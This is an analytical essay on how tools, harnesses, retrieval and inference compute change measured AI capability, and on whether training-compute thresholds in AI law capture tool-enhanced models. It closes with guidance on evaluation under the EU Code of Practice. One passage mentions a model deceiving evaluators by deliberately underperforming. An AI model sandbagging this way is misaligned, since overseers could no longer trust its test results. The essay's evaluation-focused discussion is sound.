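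The scores also measure efficiency, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. The score for each level is (h/a)², capped at 115%, where h is the number of actions a typical human player needs and a is the number the model takes. A model that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 gets 25%. If a model has to relearn what a button does, the extra actions lower its score even if it eventually wins.

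OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

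OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way. The two organisations disagree mainly about which baseline is fair. OpenAI argues that the standard harness handicaps the model, and that a test should use the settings its customers use because it trained the model to work with them. ARC Prize considers the adapter a form of help. It wants one minimal interface so that models from different companies are comparable, and it expects a truly general AI to succeed with that interface.

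Comparing scores across the two harnesses gives badly wrong results. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower score came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%, still 55 points above Sol's. Software vendors' claims need the same care. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against an official score of 30.16%, but the two scores may come from different sets of games.

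### Memory and code together

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated some of the effects that are combined in the ARC Prize comparison. Their harness writes every action and the resulting game board to a log file, which the model can search with whatever tools it has. They tested GPT-5.5 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with at most 500 actions per game, and added the tools step by step.

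| Tools for using the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Text search as well | 27.2% |
| Python as well | 38.3% |
| Writing and editing files as well | 41.2% |

Python made the largest difference, at 11.1 points. But an agent with all these tools and no automatic log scored only 24.0%. Removing either the log or the more powerful tools lost most of the improvement, so crediting the whole gain to one of them would be misleading. Dividing the gain properly between them would require another test with neither.

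One game shows how they work together. The player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. GPT-5.5 used the log to work out how the blocks move, wrote a program that simulates them, and had the program search for a route, which could be more than 50 actions long. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. Writing out every combination of positions would have used an enormous number of tokens, as in the cases Lin and Xu's theorem describes.

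The log also made context size matter less. When Fox and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's context window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log did no worse, while the agent without it steadily lost points.

More elaborate software added little further benefit. WorldModeler, a harness with about 600 lines of instructions and two helper agents, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. This was about 4 points more than PRO-LONG, which has 30 lines of instructions, but WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Both scores come from public games, and some of the models Fox and colleagues tested came out after the benchmark, so the developers may have trained them on similar material. Such training would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between harnesses.

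### Do small models gain more?

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) found that most tools helped only models with at least about 775 million parameters. Wikipedia search helped smaller models too, perhaps because it was easier to use. The gap between scores with and without tools was still large at 6.7 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The 775-million threshold is now mainly of historical interest, since Kang and colleagues got useful results from a 360-million-parameter model after fine-tuning it on examples from a larger one.

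Their main experiment is also the best recent evidence that a small model with code can beat a larger one without it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and a second model, the verifier, scored them to choose the final answer. When a 1-billion-parameter model first wrote code to check the calculations and discarded solutions that failed, a verifier of the same size chose better than an 8-billion-parameter verifier did without this step. The code checks increased the number of tokens used for checking by only 14%.

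The advantage narrowed as the verifier grew but didn't disappear. Checking by code helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, but lowered the score in geometry, and results dipped on the hardest problems. An interpreter can make up for a small model's weak arithmetic, but the model still has to understand the problem.

Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter model with code outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model. This comparison is less equal, because the small model had 64 attempts and the large one had one. If the solutions were of similar length, the small model used about eight times as much compute just to write them.

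On Humanity's Last Exam, too, the gains were smaller for the models that did better without tools. Tools also removed a smaller share of these models' errors, so the smaller gains don't come only from having fewer questions left to get right. The stronger models may already have known much of what a search would find, or the remaining questions may have needed insight more than information, but four models from two companies are too few to tell.

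Long games show a different pattern. NetHack is a dungeon game that can last more than 10,000 actions and ends permanently when the player dies. Fox and colleagues let agents play five games in a row and keep the log from one to the next. Each game is scored by how likely a human who got equally far would be to win. With the log, the average best score over five games rose from 13.5% to 24.5% for GPT-5.6 and from 5.1% to 11.3% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The stronger model gained more points but improved less in proportion to its original score. On ARC-AGI-3, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for three models, although Claude Fable 5 scored far higher than the other two.

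In one series, Kimi reached 37.9%, its highest score in 75 games. GPT-6 Astra's highest published score without the log was 20.6%, but that was from only five games. When Kimi's games are also taken five at a time, its highest score averages 11.3%, well below Astra's.

These results fit the pattern suggested by the retrieval experiments, in which models of middling ability gain most. The gain also depends on what the model lacks. A calculator helps models that make arithmetic mistakes, and most of those models are small. A record of thousands of past actions helps even the strongest models, because none of them can remember a long game without one. Tools don't consistently favour small or large models, and comparisons based on short questions probably understate how much tools add to large ones.

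### Why most of these gains have no compute equivalent

The results for Humanity's Last Exam give one pair of scores per model but omit each model's training compute, so nobody can fit the curve that Davidson and colleagues' method requires. Comparing models from different companies wouldn't solve this, because their data and training methods also differ.

No bare model can operate a computer or do the chemistry agent's laboratory work. The forum comment on the *System Card* for Mythos 5 reports that the model scored 85.0% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but it would score zero without a means to click and type. Every model also needs a harness to play ARC-AGI-3, so researchers can compare harnesses but have no bare score to start from.

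Converting score gains into training compute is meaningless when scores are close to 100%, even with a fitted curve. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 scores followed an S-shaped curve as steep as the one Fang and colleagues fitted for exam questions, but with a maximum of 100%. Moving from 98.6% to 99.9% would then count as about 2,000 times more training compute. But Astra got both scores in the same harness at different reasoning settings, and it got the lower score with more reasoning.

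### What can be reported instead

The difference in score is the simplest alternative, provided that testers keep the model, questions and reasoning effort the same. Testers should also report the number of attempts. In the PRO-LONG experiment, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% per run, but taking the best of its five runs on each game gave 60.1%. The second figure is relevant if a user can recognise success and try again, but misleading if only the first attempt counts.

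Differences in score are a poor measure of how much work a system can take over. Testers can estimate this better by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and finding the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Suppose an AI research assistant completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour without tools, and half of those that take four hours with them. The tools have then made the tasks it can handle four times longer. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no fixed maximum, but it stops being useful when the longest tasks in the test become too easy. It also depends on what equipment the people had. ARC Prize points out that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a score that Astra achieves with such tools measures the model and its tools together, under different conditions from the human test.

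Cost should be reported alongside both measures, because tools can raise or lower it. WorldModeler's extra 4 points took nearly six times as many tokens, but at high reasoning effort the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 45 points and cut the cost from $40,705 to $18,817.

A plain count of tokens can mislead, since companies charge different prices for different kinds. For GPT-5.5, Fox and colleagues therefore convert everything into the equivalent number of new input tokens:

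billed tokens = new input + 6 × output + 0.1 × reused input

Suppose an agent reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 10 million stored ones and writes 100,000. If the stored tokens are billed as the equivalent of 0.6 million new ones and the written tokens as 1 million, the total is 2.6 million, which costs $13 at $5 per million. Rereading accounts for 90% of the tokens but only about 23% of the cost, so an agent that keeps consulting a long record of its work may be much cheaper than its token count suggests.

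## Do training-compute thresholds miss models made capable by tools?

Training-compute thresholds probably do miss such models if the concern is that a model will reach some fixed level of dangerous capability. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need only 1.6 times as much training compute to reach the European threshold, and many tools and datastores have added the equivalent of a larger increase on the tasks they suit. But a smaller model usually remains less capable than larger models with the same tools. Critics of thresholds mostly focus on whether a model reaches the fixed level, while defenders mostly focus on how models rank, so they can agree on the measurements and still disagree about the law.

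### The case against the thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that retrieval, which developers often add after training, contributes little or nothing to the operation count but gives the model current outside knowledge, which matters for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A long context can have the same effect. Hooker argues that if a user can paste sensitive biological data into the input, the number of training operations may be irrelevant.

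She also objects that a training-compute count for one model can't measure a whole system. Many products pass a request through several models in turn, and the rules she examined didn't say whether to add up their training compute. Three models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would together exceed the European threshold, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although each is well below it.

Hooker's evidence that small models are catching up is less useful here. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B. These comparisons are based on parameter counts, and newer small models are often trained on far more text per parameter, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in size. The gains also reflect progress in training more than the use of tools.

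*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that risk comes from a model combined with particular data, whether the model gets that data during training or in use. The paper imagines a system that reads two introductory textbooks, one in physics and one in chemistry, and works out how to build a toy rocket, although neither book explains how. By contrast, an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

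Most of their own comparisons involve narrow image models and are weak evidence about general-purpose language models. But they cite a result in which fine-tuning for retrieval made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 better than GPT-3.5 at answering questions. They also list Meta's Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in the running example, so the example describes a model that anyone can already download.

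In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter make a broader case:

- **Operations differ in value.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the same amount of further pre-training would hardly have changed the score.
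- **Some operations go uncounted.** Developers train parent models for distillation and reward models for reinforcement learning, and the usual counts leave both out.
- **Capability in use depends on the surrounding system.** OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model a far more capable programmer through its scaffold and tools.

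A regulator could at least partly fix the first two problems by weighting operations differently or counting more of them. That wouldn't help with tools, because connecting a model to a search engine adds almost no operations to the count. Epoch AI expects the gap in capability between models on their own and well-designed systems to widen.

The post still doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds, partly because compute is easy to estimate in advance and to check afterwards. The most advanced capabilities will also probably keep appearing in models trained with the most compute. The post concludes only that compute could become a worse way to find models with those capabilities.

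### A 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one

The largest claimed jump comes from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its inference compute rose by four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times. Earlier research had found that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. Ord's rule of thumb takes a value within that range:

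effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

For his example, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to his 10^27. The ends of the range would give 10^26 and 10^28.

Using 10,000 times the compute would be feasible for a single important task, though not for every request. Answering the question about Seville took the 70-billion-parameter model about 7 × 10^14 FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the model's training compute. A single chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second would finish in about five hours at 40% of that rate, although chips usually run less efficiently than that when generating text.

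Ord himself points out the main weakness, which is that many ways of using more inference compute reach a plateau, and getting past it takes new research. In 2025 he thought AI companies were raising these plateaus quickly, because OpenAI had shown that o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

He also suggests that OpenAI's deep research product may outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP. That advantage wouldn't come from longer reasoning alone. Fang and colleagues note that commercial products of this kind probably combine retrieval, tools the model controls and extra inference compute.

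### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler cite the same estimate as Hooker for the effect of post-training enhancements, a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. So they disagree with Hooker mainly about what a threshold is supposed to do.

Heim and Koessler argue that a training-compute threshold should pick out models that deserve a closer look. Training compute is only loosely linked to capabilities, and capabilities are only loosely linked to risk, so crossing a threshold should mostly lead to duties such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. The evaluation can then determine which safeguards the model needs. Similarly, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, but this doesn't imply that a platform with 44 million is harmless.

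*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes thresholds as a way to pre-select models for attention. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in them first.

Using the threshold only as a filter answers some of Hooker's objections well. She points out that two models trained with the same number of operations count as equally risky under a threshold, even if only one has had safety training. The evaluation that follows the filter can distinguish them.

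It is a weaker answer to her point about retrieval. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its evaluation reveals the mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not be evaluated at all.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to base the threshold on what enhanced systems such as ChatGPT can do, and suggest a possible safety buffer of about one order of magnitude for enhancements that don't exist yet. For example, if a regulator thinks that models trained with 10^26 FLOP become dangerous with current tools, the buffer would put the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. They doubt that enhancements will let models "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some enhancements work better in larger models.

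Newer evidence supports training-compute thresholds for models without tools. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used the 98th percentile of scores to leave out a few extreme results. Among models that had only been pre-trained, those with more compute sometimes scored lower. After fine-tuning and other later training, the best attainable score rose much more consistently with compute.

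On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one group of models also fit the group released next, with the share of newer models above the curve within two percentage points of the expected share. On difficult competition mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve. Training compute is therefore still a useful guide to how well developers can get a model to perform on many tests, but the models took these tests without a search engine or a code interpreter.

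### What more inference buys

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checks Ord's argument against published benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If a model trained with less compute than that could reach the same capabilities by using more compute at inference, the ban would be much easier to get around.

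He combined scores and token counts from the company Artificial Analysis with estimates of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI. For each of four benchmarks, he grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. More tokens generally improved the scores at first, but the gains shrank and eventually stopped. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token count.

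The post also estimates how much inference can replace training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla says that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude therefore requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. But the token counts he cites differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated earlier.

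Both figures are consistent with Ord's rule of thumb. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, then one order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, the value Ord uses. If it takes 1.2, the equivalent is more than 0.8. If either rate held over the whole range, 10,000 times more inference would be equivalent to about 700 to 2,800 times more training compute, and Ord's claim would be roughly right.

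Tokens are also an imprecise measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because larger models use more operations per token. A model trained with ten times as much compute, with the increase split equally between size and data, uses about three times as much compute per token. The smaller model, which uses 14.4 times as many tokens, would therefore need only 4.6 times as many operations.

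So the evidence against Ord is the plateaus, which suggest that the exchange stops working long before a model has gained three orders of magnitude. The post's conclusion that Ord's argument about inference in deployed models is "weakened" seems fair, but the data are limited. Companies don't disclose most of the training-compute figures, there are few results for each combination of training and inference, and the benchmarks are mostly scientific and mathematical. The analysis also pools models from different dates. If the models with the most training compute tend to be newer, some of their advantage could come from better training methods.

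In each half-year the gains eventually stopped, but the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally increased over time. The analysis also excludes repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and software picks out the good ones. This method is useful precisely when an attacker can recognise a success.

Ord also describes a route that Ruiloba Portilla considers harder to dismiss. A developer can use a model with a lot of inference compute to write high-quality training data, train a new model on it and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis benchmark set at a given level of performance fell about 73-fold per year, so producing such data is getting cheaper too. He found no direct evidence that companies have completed this loop.

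### What carries over to tools

Writers on thresholds often treat tools as another form of inference scaling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, lists retrieval alongside chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-n sampling as techniques that can change a model's risk without further training. All three can do this, but they have different limits.

A model that reasons for longer still has only the information in its weights and its input. It can combine facts, notice errors and try another approach, but it can't supply missing facts such as last summer's temperatures in Seville. If longer reasoning stops raising a model's scores, the model may just be missing information, in which case a tool could raise them again.

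When Fang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each GPQA physics question many times and took the majority answer, its score rose only from 28.3% to 28.4%. Retrieval with reranking raised it to 36.0%. On MATH-500, the two methods helped about equally. Lin and Xu's experiment with Python showed that a code interpreter can also get past a limit on reasoning.

Retrieval may especially help small models. Zhang and colleagues report that, by early 2026, the best models with about 13 billion parameters could reach 94% on the difficult mathematics benchmark but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that depends more on knowledge. Later training had largely closed the gap with bigger models in competition mathematics but left a large gap in knowledge. A datastore could reduce the knowledge gap, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this and MMLU-Pro also requires some reasoning.

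The evidence on reasoning carries over better when a task requires a lot of judgement. An agent investigating why a laboratory procedure failed has to choose what to search for, recognise an unreliable source and decide when to abandon an idea. Those decisions depend on the model, and a weak model may run more searches without getting closer to an answer. A scaffold that mostly makes a model try again is likely to plateau in the same way as other kinds of repeated reasoning.

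Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models gives mixed evidence on whether larger models make better use of extra inference. Training gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute as training gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. But on tau2-bench, where models act as customer-service agents and call tools, the smaller model gained more. The comparison is weak evidence either way because it tests each model at only two levels of reasoning effort, low and high.

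### The running example and the legal thresholds

The 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. To match a model without tools at the European threshold, it needs a gain of:

10^25 / (6.3 × 10^24) ≈ 1.6

To match one at the Californian threshold, it needs a gain of:

10^26 / (6.3 × 10^24) ≈ 16

The table shows the model's training compute multiplied by gains that Fang and colleagues measured for a document store and Davidson and colleagues estimated for tools and an agent.

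| Enhancement and test | Scale at which the gain was measured | Gain | Equivalent training compute for the 70-billion-parameter model (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, questions in other languages | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | None | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Document store, humanities exams | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.55 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Document store, all MMLU exams | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.9 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
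| Document store, science and technology exams | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Document store with majority voting and varied passages, all MMLU exams | 8 billion parameters | 11.1 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| LATS agent, short programming problems | About 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Above 10 | Above 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Toolformer, facts, arithmetic and dates | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Above 20 | Above 1.3 × 10^26 |

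Most of these gains are large enough to match a bare model at 10^25, but only the last is clearly large enough to match one at 10^26. The 70-billion-parameter model might not get the same gains, because each was measured on one benchmark or group of benchmarks, and all were measured on models trained with less compute. The estimates for Toolformer and LATS are also less reliable than the controlled measurements of document stores.

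The gain of 11.1 includes the effect of majority voting, which isn't a tool. Nobody has measured the combined effect of giving one large model a datastore, an interpreter and a good scaffold.

A gain of 1.6 is very easy to reach, however. On the curve that Fang and colleagues fitted for MMLU, a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would score 85.2%, one trained with 10^25 would score 86.4%, and one trained with 10^26 would score 90.4%. All three scores are extrapolated well beyond the largest model they trained, but the first two differ by only 1.2 points. Better instructions or a slightly better training dataset could change a score by one or two points. Adding a document store raised their largest model's score by 5.5 points.

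Suitable tools would therefore very likely let the 70-billion-parameter model match a model without tools trained at the European threshold on some tasks. They could plausibly also let it match one trained with 10^26 operations on tasks that a tool can mostly complete by itself, such as arithmetic or looking up facts. There is no good measurement of this effect for the long, complicated tasks that worry regulators most.

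It also matters whether tools improve a model at the same things as more training would. To check this for retrieval, Fang and colleagues looked at the MMLU exam questions that their 6.4-billion-parameter model had got wrong. Retrieval and a larger model corrected answers across a similar mix of subjects, including law, psychology and mathematics. But the larger model changed the answers to 39.7% of all MMLU questions, while retrieval changed only 28.1%. They suggest that the model often doesn't use the passages it receives. On exam questions, retrieval resembles extra training fairly well, though it affects fewer answers. A calculator or a laboratory database would probably have a much narrower effect.

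### A fixed danger level or a place in the ranking

The comparison so far, between a smaller model with tools and a larger one without, makes sense only if regulators chose the threshold by looking at models without tools. If they followed Heim and Koessler's advice, they looked at systems with tools, and the threshold already accounts for part of the gain those tools provide.

Suppose that enhancements multiplied a model's effective training compute by g₀ when regulators chose a threshold T, and that they now multiply it by g. A model trained with compute C reaches the capability that regulators had in mind when:

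C × g ≥ T × g₀, which is the same as g / g₀ ≥ T / C

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example and the European threshold, T / C is 1.6. If enhancements multiplied effective compute by 5 when regulators chose the threshold and multiply it by 10 now, they have improved by a factor of 2. That is more than 1.6, so the model has reached the level that was supposed to trigger an evaluation. Its effective compute is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model right at the threshold when regulators chose it.

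But a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can use the new tools too, which raises its effective compute to 10^26 FLOP. That is still 1.6 times the effective compute of the smaller model, which has passed the old danger level without moving up in the ranking.

This calculation assumes that enhancements help every model by the same factor, which is only roughly true. It also needs a value for g₀, but Hooker complains that none of the governments explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26. Nobody can therefore say with confidence which tools, if any, the thresholds allow for.

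In the retrieval experiment by Fang and colleagues, the second-largest of five models beat the largest when only the smaller of the two had the document store. When all five had the store, they ranked in the same order as without it, but the gap between the smallest and the largest narrowed from 27.6 to 21.2 points.

The ranking can change if the models don't have the same access to tools and data. A company behind a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and restrict which tools customers connect. Anyone who downloads a smaller model's weights can remove its restrictions and attach a private datastore. The smaller model may therefore be more useful to an attacker, even though the larger one would be more capable with the same tools and data.

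Ord's example is about reaching a fixed level of capability. His 10^24 model, with 10,000 times more inference, matches a 10^27 model with no extra inference. Hooker's argument about retrieval is also about a fixed level, because outside knowledge can make a biological attack easier whether or not a better model exists. Gupta and colleagues' concern about sensitive data is about a fixed level too. But Hooker's discussion of small models that beat large ones is about how models rank against each other.

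Epoch AI considers a fixed level of capability when it compares o3 with and without tools, and how models rank against each other when it says that compute can still identify models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler make this distinction explicitly. They accept that enhancements can raise a model's absolute capabilities but think they are less likely to change how it compares with models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Their case for using compute as a filter relies mainly on the ranking, and their safety buffer addresses the problem of a fixed level.

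Ruiloba Portilla's finding that more training helps at every token budget is also about how models rank, because it compares models given equal inference. But MIRI's proposed ban is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of capability, so the finding does little to support it. The plateaus matter more for the ban because they limit how capable a model below the compute threshold can become.

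A law meant to prevent serious harm should usually judge a system against a fixed level of dangerous capability rather than against other systems. A system that can guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen isn't made safe by another system that does it better. The ranking still matters somewhat, because defenders can use more capable systems to detect an attack or to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. Heim and Koessler note that a society can also become better or worse at coping with a given capability. Both points justify revising the danger level from time to time, but not ignoring it.

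The AI Act mixes the two. It sets out to address large-scale harm, but its definition of high-impact capabilities depends on the ranking.

Transformer's argument about timing is a partial answer. If dangerous capabilities appear first in models above the threshold, evaluators may find them there before smaller models with better tools catch up, which would give regulators some warning. To use that warning, regulators would have to lower the threshold or cover the smaller models another way before those models caught up, and the published gains don't show how long that would take.

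Lowering the threshold would also bring more models above it, when their number is already growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 of them would exceed 10^26. It warned that such growth could strain regulators and burden more developers than necessary. Better tools are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computation brings more models above it each year, and many of those may not need an evaluation.

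## How should a model be tested with its full tool access?

Testers should give a model the best available tools, scaffold and prompts, treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and require safeguards before it reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues gave this advice in 2023, and the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models now includes a version of each recommendation. Neither source specifies how far below the dangerous level safeguards should be required, and "full tool access" can mean very different things unless the tester defines it.

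### The lower bound and the buffer

A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability because somebody may later find a better way to use the same weights. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. The model solved 48.1% of the problems alone and 68.1% with Reflexion, an agent from March 2023 that lets the model review its failed attempts. In October, the LATS agent raised the score to 86.9%, which its developers later revised to 83.8%. A tester who relied on Reflexion that spring would have underestimated the model's October score by about 16 points.

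A safety buffer allows for such improvements by triggering protective measures early. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks a model has to pass. Their example comes from Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task by succeeding in 10% of attempts and reached the threshold by passing at least half of the tasks.

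Suppose a test has 20 tasks. A model that completes 10 of them in one of every ten attempts, and never completes the others, reaches the threshold with an average success rate of 5%. If passing a task required success in half of the attempts, the same model would not pass any of the tasks.

The low pass mark makes sense partly because people can try again, which helps when they can tell which attempt worked. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate has a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With 22 attempts, the chance is 90%.

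The low pass mark also leaves room for better tools. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to HumanEval scores, on which each tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds of success by 1.164. Moving from 10% to 50% raises the log-odds by ln 9, so the equivalent increase in training compute is:

10^(ln 9 / 1.164) ≈ 77

On short programming problems, then, a model at the 10% rule's limit would need enhancements equivalent to multiplying its training compute by about 77 to succeed half the time. Dangerous tasks may not follow the same curve, and the rule gives no warning if adding one missing tool raises success from almost nothing to 50%.

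### What the tester has to write down

| Setting | What to specify | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every program the model can call | An interpreter does calculations the model would get wrong |
| Datastore | The documents, their date and the search method | A missing page can look like a missing ability |
| Internet | Live, recorded or none, and any blocked sites | Live pages change and may contain the answers |
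| Permissions | What the model may read, run, send or buy | A model that can only read cannot finish some tasks |
| Scaffold | The code, the instructions and the handling of memory | A model may lose track of its own earlier work |
| Effort | The reasoning setting and the limits on tokens and time | A long task may run out of budget before it fails |
| Attempts | How many, and who or what picks the answer | A rare success counts only if somebody recognises it |
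| Fine-tuning | The data and compute used to prepare the model | Practice with a tool can matter as much as the tool |
| Safeguards | On, off or bypassed | A refusal can look like an inability |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that two companies serving the same model can offer materially different capabilities. For example, one may allow a shorter context or store the weights at lower precision. The network therefore asks evaluators to record the provider as well as the model, and to investigate if their first results differ much from published ones.

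A model can fail a task that it is capable of doing. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an ambiguous task or a broken harness can cause an agent to fail. If a search tool returns an error on every call, the model is in effect being tested without search, and the final score won't show this. Evaluators find such faults by reading transcripts of the failed runs.

### One model, different verdicts

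Suppose a tester decides that a programming model needs safeguards once it can solve 70% of a set of problems. Lifland and colleagues list results for code-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, that can illustrate such a test.

| Specification | HumanEval problems solved | Verdict at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem | 47.0% | Below |
| Many programs, of which software submits one after running tests the model wrote | 65.8% | Below |
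| Ten programs, at least one of which works | 74.9% | Above |
| A hundred programs, at least one of which works | 92.1% | Above |

Each specification is reasonable for some user. The top row fits a customer who runs the model's first answer without checking it. The second row describes a system that has a code interpreter but no reliable way to confirm success. The bottom two rows fit an attacker who can try each program on a copy of the target system, because the attacker loses very little when an attempt fails.

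The tester therefore needs to describe who might misuse the model, and how, before choosing the settings. A buffer helps with the borderline case. If the tester required safeguards at 60%, the model would also be above that level under the second specification. Under the first, it would still be 13 points below, so a buffer of that size wouldn't make up for choosing the wrong user.

### The EU Code of Practice

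The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the testing rules that deal most directly with tools. The code is voluntary. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof.

Appendix 3.2 of the code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by performing badly on purpose. The code's examples of suitable methods include changing the scaffold, the tools and the inference compute, and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, signatories must match two things:

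- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under examination;
- the context in which people are expected to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tool access.

The expected context covers integrations that the developer plans or is considering. It also covers those already in use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, a company that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it with web search must test it with equivalent search. If the company knows that customers connect a rival's similar model to laboratory databases, it probably has to test its own model with such databases too.

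A private database the company has never heard of falls outside the expected context, but the rule about misuse could still cover it. If the people in a misuse scenario could assemble a comparable collection of papers, the evaluators have to match that. Together, the two rules largely rule out testing the model without tools when everyone will use it with them.

Under the code, evaluators should also have enough compute for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. Where appropriate, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as adequate time for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search.

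Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains how they elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples may show that a tool was failing or that the model kept refusing, but five are too few to establish a success rate.

Under the code, adding tools after release can also require a developer to update its report. The developer must do so if a change materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and the code lists "access to additional tools" and more inference compute among the possible causes. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

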